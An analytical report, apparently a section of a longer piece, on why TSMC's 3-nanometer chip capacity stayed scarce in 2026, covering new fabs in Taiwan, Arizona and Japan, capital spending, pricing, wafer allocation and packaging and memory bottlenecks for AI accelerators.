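If the existing fabs start 180,000 wafers a month, they start 2.16 million a year. The new fabs would add less than 5% to that in 2027 and about 25% in 2028. Many of the chips from wafers started in 2027 won't reach customers until 2028.

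A one-quarter delay at the first Tainan fab would cut its 2027 output by more than half, to about 37,000 wafers. The same delay at the Arizona fab would remove almost all of its 2027 output, a loss of only about 12,000 wafers.

### The $265 billion for Arizona

The 3-nanometer fab accounts for a small part of TSMC's total commitment in Arizona, which has grown in five steps.

| Announced | Total | Main addition |
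|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Second fab, for 3-nanometer |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Third fab, for 2-nanometer or below |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | More fabs for 2-nanometer and below, and more packaging plants |

TSMC hasn't published the cost of the second fab alone, but in 2022 it raised its planned spending by $28 billion, mostly for that fab. That increase is about a tenth of the $265 billion total. Nearly all the rest is for newer nodes, packaging and research, so the extra $100 billion won't directly relieve the 3-nanometer shortage. It could help indirectly if customers move their designs to 2-nanometer.

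Chen reported that tools would start arriving at the third fab in September 2027 and that site preparation for the fourth had begun. If the third takes as long to equip as the second, it will start production around the middle of 2028. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* quotes Wei as saying in October 2025 that TSMC would bring 2-nanometer production to Arizona faster because of AI demand.

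TSMC gave no completion date for the projects in the July announcement. Wei said the $100 billion would probably pay for four or more fabs, counting packaging plants, and that the schedule would depend on the market, according to LSEG's transcript. Analysts at Morningstar suspect TSMC is keeping the timing vague so it can slow down if AI construction weakens temporarily.

TSMC had already scheduled groundbreaking on a fifth phase, part of the $100 billion program, for December 4, according to EconoTimes. The tax credit gives TSMC a reason to start early, because the version Congress passed in July 2025 covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. The company could then equip the buildings more slowly if demand fell.

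In October Wei said TSMC had also sent a team to assess sites in Texas. He confirmed talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used there. Neither project has a published plan for 3-nanometer production.

### What production abroad costs

TSMC describes the cost of its overseas fabs as a reduction in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. In January, April and July it forecast a reduction of 2 to 3 percentage points in the early stages, widening to 3 to 4 points later. In October Wendell Huang said the figure for 2026 would be close to 2 points. TSMC's forecast for 2025 had also been too high, and it cut that estimate from 2–3 points to 1–2 on its October 2025 call, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

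A 2-point reduction comes to $3.5 billion on expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. A 3- to 4-point reduction would cost $5.3 billion to $7.0 billion at the same revenue, and more as revenue grows.

The reduction depends on both the difference in margins and the amount of production abroad:

margin lost = overseas share of revenue × (margin in Taiwan − margin abroad)

TSMC's margin forecast can get worse even while the Arizona site becomes more efficient, because overseas fabs can also grow as a share of revenue. Huang gave this reason in October, when he said more US fabs would ramp up in the coming years. As a hypothetical example, if overseas fabs bring in 5% of revenue at a margin 40 points below Taiwan's, they lower the company's margin by 2 points. If their share doubles to 10% and the gap narrows to 35 points, they lower it by 3.5 points.

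Chen reports that the first Arizona fab, which makes 4-nanometer chips, now contributes to profits, although a profitable fab can still lower the average margin.

Part of the difference in 3-nanometer costs will come from the age of the tools. Companies spread the cost of equipment over several years as depreciation. On the April call, Haas Liu of Bank of America noted that some of TSMC's first 3-nanometer tools would be fully depreciated by 2027, and Huang replied that margins at that stage are generally very high. Arizona's new tools will start depreciating just as the oldest ones in Tainan finish. The new Tainan fabs will also have new tools to depreciate, so it would be fairer to compare Arizona with them than with Taiwan's average.

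### Who wants supply outside Taiwan

TSMC says it builds abroad because customers "value some geographic flexibility" and governments provide the necessary support. Some customers have said they will pay for that flexibility. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan, and that a more resilient supply was worth the difference. On a $20,000 wafer, the premium would be between $1,000 and $4,000. That is small compared with the price of a finished AI accelerator, but it matters much more for a cheap chip.

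Investors are less enthusiastic. They paid more attention to the weaker margin forecast and the extra $100 billion than to TSMC's record second-quarter earnings, according to *TSMC's US$100 billion bet* (Chen, 2026). Morningstar views the Arizona plans more favorably, as a hedge against tariffs and geopolitical risk as well as a response to demand. Heavy US tariffs could make imported chips cost American customers more than American-made ones, even though American fabs are more expensive.

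The US government wants a domestic supply of advanced chips in case a war, a blockade or a disaster cuts off Taiwan. It also wants the jobs. According to EconoTimes, the wider Arizona project will support more than 21,000 permanent positions.

Japan wants to rebuild its chip industry. Takashi Kimura, the governor of Kumamoto, welcomed the 3-nanometer plan as the start of a new wave of "creative reconstruction". TSMC is also expanding its packaging, chip design and image sensor work in Japan (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*). *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) found that production, investment and hiring had risen sharply on Kyushu, the island that includes Kumamoto, but that local companies had so far received only a limited share of the new spending.

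Critics in Taiwan worry that the overseas fabs will take away jobs and weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help defend the island because they need its chips. TSMC responds that it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the company's position in January was that a significant share of future 2-nanometer capacity would be in the United States, while Taiwan would remain the main base. The critics have less reason to worry about 3-nanometer production, since TSMC's latest addition is in Tainan.

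### Taiwan's share in 2028

No published estimate breaks down TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2028 by country. The table combines the figures above with 180,000 wafers a month from existing fabs in Taiwan.

| Wafers a month | Taiwan | Arizona | Japan | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, with some fabs still filling | 224,000 | 21,000 | Almost none | 92% |
| All four new fabs full | 230,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 86% |
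| Same, but Arizona twice as large | 230,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 78% |

Taiwan's share would be lower if TSMC moved some Tainan tools from 3-nanometer to 2-nanometer, and higher if the existing fabs grew beyond 180,000, as the Taiwanese press expects. In either case, it is unlikely to fall below three-quarters by the end of 2028.

Even so, Arizona could matter a great deal in an emergency. AI chips used roughly 95,000 3-nanometer wafers a month in 2026, if SemiAnalysis's figure for their share and the Economic Daily News totals are right. An Arizona fab at full capacity could supply nearly a third of that if it made only AI chips.

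AI processors also need advanced packaging. In January TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so the plant is unlikely to open before 2028. Unless customers find another company to package them in the United States, the first AI dies from Arizona's 3-nanometer fab will have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

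## Is the expansion historic in scale?

TSMC is spending more money and building more fabs than ever before, but its spending is not a record share of its revenue. It plans capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than double the 2024 total. That is about 35% of expected revenue, compared with more than half in 2021, during its previous big expansion. Adding 3-nanometer fabs so late in the node's life is more unusual than the amount TSMC is spending.

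The word "historic" comes from the press. Two Chinese articles used it in their headlines on September 3, 2026: Cailianshe's *台积电历史性扩张* (2026) and 李's *AI需求推动，台积电历史性扩张* (2026). Both describe TSMC's whole building program, which includes only a few 3-nanometer fabs. In October, TSMC executive C.C. Wei similarly called the pace of expansion unprecedented, according to the Chinese transcript in 张.

### Cliff Hou's figures

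The September headlines followed a talk by Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer, at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show on September 2. Hou said TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan at once, which it had never done before, and another five or six abroad. It could previously build only four or five at a time, according to *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％* (林, 2026). Hou said even the larger number was "still not enough to meet demand", according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026).

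Hou also said that TSMC's July forecast of its own equipment needs was 1.9 times its forecast from the end of 2025. He said he had seen nothing like it in 30 years.

Accounts differ on the intermediate figure. 林, who covered the talk for the Liberty Times, reports that the forecast had reached 1.5 after one quarter. Newtalk新聞's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), which carries a Central News Agency report, gives the same figure. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, gives 1.25, citing Bloomberg and Taiwanese media. The 1.5 figure is more reliable because two newsrooms that covered the event reported it separately. It would mean that more than half of the increase came before April, when TSMC announced its first three new 3-nanometer fabs, whereas the 1.25 figure would put almost three-quarters of it afterward.

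Hou, who also chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, was speaking to suppliers and urged TSMC's partners to build capacity faster, so he had a reason to stress how much TSMC needed. But Wei gave investors the same construction figures six weeks later.

Hou said the biggest constraint was a shortage of construction workers, according to Cailianshe, and that equipment suppliers were under pressure to deliver. 三立新聞網's *半導體大師對談 台積、聯發科曝台灣瓶頸* (2026) lists electricity as another constraint. TSMC had already begun helping its contractors hire. It organized a job fair for September 18 at a university in Tainan, where 25 suppliers, including construction firms, offered more than 2,200 jobs. Some of the construction and electrical jobs paid up to NT$85,000 a month, according to 三立新聞網's *相信魏哲家！台積電25家頂級供應商南下搶人 月薪上看8.5萬* (2026).

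### Twice as many fabs, or four times?

Hou's comparison suggests that TSMC has about four times as many fabs under construction as it used to. Other company figures suggest the pace has only doubled.

At a symposium in May, TSMC vice president Bor-Zen Tien counted 18 fabs and advanced packaging plants that were under construction or had recently broken ground, TVBS reported. Five were for packaging. The pace in 2025 and 2026 was twice the average of the previous seven years, when TSMC opened about four a year. Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026), which draws on material for the same event, says TSMC planned to build nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026. In September, IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) gave a higher count, citing the Taipei Times.

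| Source | Projects in 2026 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, May | 9 planned for the year | Not given |
| TVBS, May | 18 under way or just started | About 4 opened a year |
| 林, September | 18 or 19 under way | 4 or 5 at a time |
| IntelliNews, September | 25 during the year | 5 or 6 added a year |
| 张, October | Nearly 20 in the transcript, nearly 25 in the article's summary | Not given |

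Most of these numbers fit together once the yearly rate is separated from the number under way:

projects under way = projects started each year × years each one takes

Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build. At nine starts a year, TSMC would have 18 to 27 projects under way, a range that includes both 18 and 25. At four a year, it would have had 8 to 12, about twice the "four or five" Hou remembered. Hou's figure may therefore be closer to a yearly rate, or may describe a period before the last expansion. Doubling is the safer estimate of the increase because it compares one yearly rate with another.

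None of these counts measures capacity, because fabs differ greatly in size and a packaging plant makes no new wafers at all.

### Capital expenditure and revenue

Spending is easier to compare across years. The table's figures for 2021 to 2023 come from TSMC's annual results. Cailianshe gives the spending for 2024 and 2025, and *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* gives 2025 revenue and its growth over 2024. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% and left its spending budget unchanged.

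| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | $56.8 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | About $176 billion | 34–36% |

The 2026 budget is a record in dollars. By the end of September TSMC had spent $40.6 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025. Relative to revenue, though, the budget is close to those of the previous two years and far below that of 2021. Spending is due to rise by 47% to 56% in 2026, less than in 2021, when it rose by about 74% from $17.2 billion the year before.

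Analysts call the last column of the table capital intensity. In April, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said TSMC didn't expect "a sudden surge in capital intensity" over the next several years, because revenue should grow faster than spending if the company did its job well. There has been no such surge so far. In April, TSMC planned to spend close to $56 billion and expected revenue to grow by more than 30%, which implied a ratio of up to 35%. By October both numbers were higher and the ratio had barely changed. But spending is growing slightly faster than revenue in 2026, the opposite of what Huang had hoped.

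The 2021 expansion also came with a multi-year plan. On the April call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley recalled that management had forecast in 2021 that it would spend about $100 billion over three years. TSMC spent about $97 billion from 2021 to 2023. If it keeps to its budget, it will spend $131 billion to $135 billion from 2024 to 2026, roughly 37% more. Its revenue from 2024 to 2026 will be almost twice as high as from 2021 to 2023.

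TSMC has not published a budget for 2027, but Huang said in October that total spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion spent in the past three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 张. Even at $90 billion, spending would return to its 2021 share of revenue only if revenue fell below about $170 billion, less than TSMC expects for 2026.

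TSMC's spending is growing faster than the rest of the industry's. SEMI, a trade association, expects world sales of chipmaking equipment to rise by 23.2% in 2026, to $165.9 billion. TSMC doesn't publish how much of its budget goes to equipment, but if the share is 70%, the company will buy about 26% of the world total in 2026, up from about 21% in 2025. That helps explain why Hou directed his remarks at suppliers.

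### Why the budget hasn't risen by 90%

TSMC's equipment forecast rose 90%, but its 2026 spending plan is only about 15% higher than the $52 billion to $56 billion it announced in January. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* points out this mismatch and notes that the number of tools and their cost don't have to change at the same rate. A packaging tool, for example, can cost a small fraction of what a lithography scanner does.

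Timing probably matters more, because much of the added equipment may arrive in 2027. If equipment made up 70% of the January budget, or $37.8 billion at the midpoint, multiplying that by 1.9 and leaving spending on buildings unchanged gives a total of $88 billion. That is far more than TSMC is spending in 2026 but close to what Goldman Sachs and UBS expect for 2027. The match could be a coincidence, because the total depends on the assumed 70%.

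The forecast's scope is also unclear. The Central News Agency describes it as the equipment TSMC would have to buy this year to meet its customers' demand, while 박 describes it as quarterly purchases. In either case, the figure measures what TSMC needs, and TSMC can't buy tools suppliers can't deliver or install them in clean rooms that haven't been built. The 1.9 figure is good evidence that demand surprised the company, but it doesn't mean TSMC will install 1.9 times as many tools.

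### Adding capacity to a mature node

The new 3-nanometer fabs are a departure from TSMC's usual practice. In April, Wei told investors that the company had in the past stopped expanding a node once it reached its planned size, according to TSMC's transcript.

This rule is sensible under normal conditions. The largest customers move to the next node after a few years and leave room for smaller ones, so the existing fabs are enough. Equipment bought late in a node's life may still be costing money after the best customers have gone. New fabs for an older node can also take up land and staff that the newest node needs.

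The 3-nanometer node differed from earlier nodes in two ways. Phone chips filled its capacity first, as usual, but most of the large AI chips reached it only in 2025 and 2026, when TSMC would normally have finished expanding. The node was also becoming more profitable. Huang said in April that its gross margin would reach the company average in the second half of 2026, more than three and a half years after volume production began.

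The first of the new Tainan fabs is due to open about four and a half years after that start, and the second more than five years after. TSMC has never published its original target for the node, so outsiders can't tell how far the new plan exceeds it.

Wei's rule already had exceptions among older technologies. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab opened in 2024 to make 22- and 28-nanometer chips, more than a decade after 28-nanometer production began. In April Wei said the company was still adding such capacity in Japan and Germany for specialized products like image sensors and car chips. The 3-nanometer ramp is TSMC's first large expansion of an advanced node whose successor is already in production.

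### The 2-nanometer ramp

The 2-nanometer ramp has a stronger claim to be the fastest in TSMC's history. At the company's North American technology symposium, Hou said five 2-nanometer fabs would ramp up in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. TSMC had never ramped five at once for a single node. According to 董, he expected first-year output to be 45% higher than 3-nanometer output in 2023, and capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028.

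The figures for 2-nanometer production again come from the press, whose estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. Economic Daily News gave the highest estimate, and its sources said Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had increased their bookings by 10% to 20%. Reaching 120,000 in December 2026 would put TSMC at most a year ahead of the earlier market estimate for 2027, which was 110,000 to 140,000, although 董 writes that it would bring TSMC to its 2027 target two years early.

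The press estimates and Hou's percentages agree reasonably well. If production averaged 55,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and then rose steadily from 60,000 to between 90,000 and 120,000, the year's average would be 65,000 to 72,500. Dividing by 1.45 gives 45,000 to 50,000 a month for 3-nanometer in 2023, which is believable for a first year that ended, by press estimates, at 50,000 to 60,000.

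Growth of 70% a year for two years would multiply 2-nanometer capacity by 2.89, from the 2026 averages above to roughly 190,000 to 210,000 wafers a month in 2028. That is more than the 180,000 reported for 3-nanometer in late 2026. In October, Wei said 2-nanometer capacity would more than double in 2027 alone. If the 70% average still holds, growth would slow to less than 45% in 2028. Alternatively, TSMC may have raised its plan since Hou spoke.

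董 contrasts the 70% with growth of about 25% a year for 3-nanometer, but the 25% covers the five years from 2022 to 2027, and new nodes grow fastest when they are small. A fairer comparison uses the early years of both. Press estimates put 3-nanometer output at about 65,000 wafers a month in September 2023 and 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025. That is growth of around 34% a year, which is still about half the rate planned for 2-nanometer.

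The 45% improvement over the 2023 record is also less impressive than it would be over a record from a stronger year, because 3-nanometer chips had few customers in 2023.

### Records in absolute terms and relative to size

TSMC's revenue in 2026 should be about 2.4 times its average for 2021 to 2024. Any measure that has risen by less has grown more slowly than the company, although higher prices account for some of the increase in revenue.

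| Measure | In absolute terms | Relative to the company's size |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Record: $60–64 billion, against $40.9 billion in 2025 | No record: 34–36% of revenue, against 53% in 2021 |
| Fabs and packaging plants | Record: about twice the earlier yearly pace | Probably no record, since revenue has grown faster |
| Change in the equipment forecast | TSMC gives no amount | Probably a record: up 90% in about seven months, the fastest Hou has seen in 30 years |
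| 2-nanometer ramp | Record: five fabs at once, and a larger first year than 3-nanometer | No record against 3-nanometer: output 45% higher, with revenue about 2.5 times that of 2023 |

The increase in 3-nanometer wafers reported in August is small by comparison. Another 30,000 a month would be 360,000 a year, about 2% of the 17 million wafers that TSMC's fabs could process in 2025. Those wafers are worth far more than the average one, but 2-nanometer production was expected to grow more over the same months. Press estimates put it at 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and as many as 120,000 in December, an increase at least twice as large as the one expected at 3 nanometers.

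## Why did 3-nanometer capacity stay scarce?

TSMC still had no wafers to spare in December 2026, two months after it was due to reach 180,000 a month at 3 nanometers. The reported increase was smaller than most estimates of the shortage, customers kept raising their orders, and chips from the added wafers won't be ready until 2027. More wafers also don't always mean more AI accelerators, because each accelerator needs packaging, memory and other parts, several of which were in short supply too. Packaging was probably the tighter limit on finished accelerators in mid-2026, but the wafer shortage looks likely to last longer.

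### A gap larger than the increase

On TSMC's July earnings call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought everyone listening assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. He asked whether the real figure was much larger. C.C. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap", according to LSEG's transcript.

Sanders's range covers more than one node, but applying it to 3-nanometer alone gives a sense of the shortage's scale. If TSMC could start 150,000 wafers a month, customers would want 195,000 to 225,000. Raising output to 180,000 would still leave them 15,000 to 45,000 short, even if demand did not grow. If demand grew by 20%, the shortage would widen to between 54,000 and 90,000 wafers a month.

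Demand kept growing. "The growth is insane this year," Wei told reporters after the company's annual meeting in June, adding that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On the October call, Wei couldn't say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow because customers were still raising their orders, according to 郑. The company said on the same call that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. The two statements don't quite agree, but TSMC didn't promise in either that the shortage would ease.

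TSMC also said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage each year. Based on Economic Daily News estimates, 3-nanometer capacity was growing much faster, by 38% to 50% in 2026, but the shortage persisted.

### Supply from September to December

Chen reported that 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply in mid-September. The 2-nanometer shortage made it harder for customers to avoid the 3-nanometer one by redesigning their chips for the newer node, since they would have to wait for capacity there too.

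On November 23, Taiwan's premier met finance and industry representatives to strengthen confidence after a series of bad news about AI. Cliff Hou of TSMC told the meeting that short-term swings hadn't changed the industry's growth trend. In its headline on the meeting, DIGITIMES said advanced capacity was still short.

In early December, Wei addressed an audience that included customers and the heads of the equipment makers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) reports that he told the customers he had no extra wafers and blamed the toolmakers. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) treats the accusation as a joke. The accusation had some basis, because TSMC had called equipment supply tight in October. But TSMC had also raised its forecast of the tools it needed by 90% in about seven months, which gave suppliers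 little time to respond.

Reports about Broadcom's supply are less clear. EconoTimes' December 4 article *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports a wafer shortage in its headline. The article says Broadcom has identified optical components and circuit boards as limits, but it doesn't quote anyone at the company or date the statement.

On September 2, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts who thought his sales forecast looked cautious that Broadcom could "ship significantly more", according to Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He worried about whether customers would install the chips on time. He said the forecast reflected both the availability of data center sites and uncertainty about supply, and that he would raise it if Broadcom could secure more supply. KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth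 is capital* reports that in October he expected money, not memory chips, to hold the company back most.

Tan's remarks support the claim that Broadcom wanted more supply in September. They don't show that TSMC wafers were its main problem, and the December article has too little detail to establish whether they were.

### How TSMC divides the wafers

TSMC doesn't publish a rule for allocating scarce wafers. It plans capacity years ahead with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy their chips, and some customers pay in advance to reserve a share. In July, Wei said TSMC was using every method it could "to maximize the support to all our customers". He also said the company checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Those checks could lead TSMC to favor customers whose buildings are finished, though Wei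 didn't say they do.

Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity, according to Chen's supply-chain sources in September. Annapurna Labs had gained capacity because Amazon was sending more AI chip designs into production. TSMC was adjusting its allocation as large customers changed their orders and their manufacturing and packaging arrangements.

The same pattern can appear even if TSMC treats all its customers equally. For example, if customers order 225,000 wafers a month and TSMC can make 180,000, it could give each customer 80% of its order.

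| Customer | Order | Receives | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90,000 | 72,000 | 40% |
| Small | 9,000 | 7,200 | 4% |
| All others | 126,000 | 100,800 | 56% |

If TSMC fills the same fraction of every order, a customer that orders ten times as many wafers as another also receives ten times as many. Nvidia's and Apple's large share of 3-nanometer wafers therefore isn't evidence that TSMC favors them. Favoritism would mean that they received a larger fraction of what they ordered than other customers did, and nobody has published those fractions.

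Filling a fixed percentage of each order would also reward exaggeration. A customer that needs 9,000 wafers and expects to receive 80% of its order has a reason to ask for 11,250. If many customers do this, the measured shortage grows even though they can't use any more chips than before.

### The price increases

Press reports in the spring said TSMC would raise 3-nanometer prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. As of December, TSMC had not confirmed that increase or any of the others in the table.

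| Reported increase | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% for 3-nanometer | Second half of 2026 | Unnamed sources in Commercial Times |
| A further 5–10% for 3-nanometer | 2027 | The same sources |
| 5–10% for 2-, 3- and 5-nanometer | 2027 | Estimate by the investment bank Nomura |

The first two come from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's story. TechNode also reported a rise of up to 15%, but it probably isn't a separate source, because its report included the Commercial Times capacity figures. Nomura's estimate, which TrendForce relayed, matches the newspaper's for 2027. Together, the increases would raise the price of a $20,000 wafer to $23,000 in 2026 and to between $24,150 and $25,300 in 2027.

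A 15% price rise would help explain the jump in 3-nanometer revenue in the third quarter. If the price of a wafer rose from $20,000 in the second quarter to $23,000 in the third, monthly sales would have grown from 169,000 wafers to 189,000, which is more believable than the larger increase implied by a constant price. But sales from inventory could also explain the jump, so the accounts don't confirm the price rise.

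Wei said in July that he would like to raise TSMC's prices four- or fivefold, but that customers couldn't survive such an increase and he didn't want to drive them out of the market. He was comparing TSMC, whose gross margin was 67.7%, with a memory company whose margin he said had reached 86%.

The effect on customers depends on how many chips they get from a wafer. The table assumes a starting price of $20,000 per wafer and 576 working phone processors on each. For Nvidia's Rubin, it uses the earlier range of 6.4 to 22.7 GPUs per wafer.

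| New wafer price | Added cost per phone processor | Added cost per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| $23,000 (up 15%) | $5 | $130–$470 |
| $80,000 (four times) | $104 | $2,600–$9,400 |

An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a 15% increase in wafer prices would hardly reduce orders from Nvidia or the cloud companies. To bring demand down to supply through price alone, TSMC would probably have to charge so much that phone companies left first. They are long-standing customers who may still be buying wafers if AI spending slows, and a customer's product takes about five years to go from choosing a technology to high-volume production. Keeping prices below that level protects these relationships, but TSMC then has to ration capacity.

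According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), supply-chain sources interpreted the October earnings call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. On prices, though, Wei confirmed only that they vary by site and technology.

### The other parts of an accelerator

Wei himself described some of the shortages of other parts, while reports of others come from an analyst's question on the October call or the EconoTimes article about Broadcom. None of these sources gives the size of a shortage.

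| Part | What it does | Main suppliers | Evidence of a shortage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Joins processor dies and memory | TSMC; Intel and ASE offer alternatives | Wei said it limited customers' growth |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Keeps data close to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High memory prices; an analyst's question |
| Package substrate | Links the package to the circuit board | Ibiden, Unimicron and others | An analyst's question |
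| Circuit boards | Connect the chips in a server | Many companies, mostly in Asia | EconoTimes, on Broadcom |
| Optical components | Carry data between machines as light | Lumentum, Coherent and others | EconoTimes, on Broadcom; an analyst on lasers |
| Power management chips | Regulate the voltage each chip receives | Infineon, Monolithic Power Systems and others | Wei said they were "definitely" short |
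| Test equipment | Finds faulty chips | Advantest, Teradyne | Wei said testers were short |

Accelerators take up a lot of packaging capacity because they are so large. In October, Wei said TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit, according to 张. That is about 4,300 square millimeters, or a square 65 millimeters on a side. CoWoS uses 300-millimeter wafers for the wiring layer that joins the dies, and about ten such squares fit on each wafer.

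The extra 3-nanometer wafers could supply 190,000 to 680,000 Rubin GPUs each month. At ten packages per CoWoS wafer, those GPUs would need 19,000 to 68,000 more CoWoS wafers a month. The August reports about faster 3-nanometer production therefore describe only part of the expansion needed to make more accelerators.

TSMC is developing packages nine and fourteen times the reticle limit. Only about five of the smaller packages fit on a round wafer, and only two of the larger. Each package would do more computing, but TSMC would need far more wafers to make the same number. According to reports, CoWoS output could rise to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. That would be enough for 2.6 million packages a month at the current largest size but only 1.3 million at nine times the reticle limit. To control costs, TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular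 panel and wastes less area at the edge.

Price is the best evidence that memory was scarce. A gross margin of 86% suggests that buyers were competing for limited supply, though the figure covers a company's whole product range and not only HBM. Wei said in July that component costs were hurting makers of phones and other consumer products. Memory companies can't quickly increase the supply of both HBM and ordinary memory, because the two share some factory space.

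A package substrate is a small, many-layered board that spreads the package's very fine connections far enough apart to join the main circuit board. Its layers contain ABF, an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. In an October question about possible constraints on AI, Laura Chen of Citigroup listed ABF along with HBM, advanced packaging, power and funding. An analyst's list is weak evidence of a shortage, but larger packages need larger substrates, so demand for substrates should grow faster than the number of accelerators.

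Chen was more definite about lasers for networks, whose supply she called tight. These lasers produce the light that carries data through optical cables. TSMC makes some optical parts with a technology called COUPE, which places the optics close to the processor to save power. COUPE production had only just begun in July, so it probably did little to ease supply in 2026.

### When the scarcest part sets the output

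The output of accelerators depends on whichever part runs out first:

accelerators = the smallest of (sets of processor dies, packaging slots, HBM stacks ÷ 8)

In an invented example, 30,000 wafers a month made on the 3-nanometer process provide dies for 600,000 accelerators. CoWoS lines process 50,000 wafers with room for ten packages each, enough for 500,000 accelerators. Memory companies deliver 4.4 million HBM stacks, enough for 550,000 accelerators that use eight stacks each, as Rubin does. All other parts are plentiful.

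| Monthly supply | Dies for | Packaging for | Memory for | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 |
| 20% more 3-nanometer wafers | 720,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 |
| Also 20% more packaging | 720,000 | 600,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 |
| Also 20% more memory | 720,000 | 600,000 | 660,000 | 600,000 |

The extra 3-nanometer wafers add no accelerators and only raise the number of unused die sets from 100,000 to 220,000 a month. Adding packaging raises output by 10% instead of 20%, because memory then becomes the limit. After all three increases, packaging limits output again, and dies for 120,000 accelerators are still left over each month.

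A customer paying for 220,000 sets of dies a month that it couldn't use would order fewer wafers, or switch some of them to chips that don't need CoWoS, such as phone processors. A severe packaging shortage should therefore eventually ease the wafer shortage.

### Were wafers or packaging the tighter limit?

Wei gave the strongest evidence that packaging was a bottleneck. When an analyst asked him in July about EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, he said, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if a packaging shortage was limiting wafer sales or soon would be. Although Wei had a reason to sound relaxed about a competitor, he had no obvious reason to tell investors that TSMC's packaging was limiting its customers.

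In March, SemiAnalysis had pointed to a shortage of wafers, estimating that wafers diverted from phones could make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs in 2026. The estimate assumes that TSMC could package the additional GPUs and that memory companies could supply 5.6 million more HBM stacks. At ten packages per wafer, the packaging would take 70,000 CoWoS wafers over the year, or about 6,000 a month. Finding that much capacity was possible, but Wei's July statement suggests that TSMC had little to spare.

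TSMC's inventory is a weak test of whether processor dies were piling up for lack of packaging. If they were, inventory should have grown. It grew in the second quarter, which the company attributed to 2-nanometer production, but fell in the third. Customers may also own many of the waiting dies, which then wouldn't appear in TSMC's accounts.

Wafers and packaging can be scarce at the same time because chips are packaged months after wafer production starts. A customer that couldn't get enough packaging in July still needed more wafer starts that month, since those wafers wouldn't reach the packaging line until about November. Phone processors also use 3-nanometer wafers but don't need CoWoS packaging. The bottleneck can move between wafer production and packaging, so TSMC shifts spending between the two.

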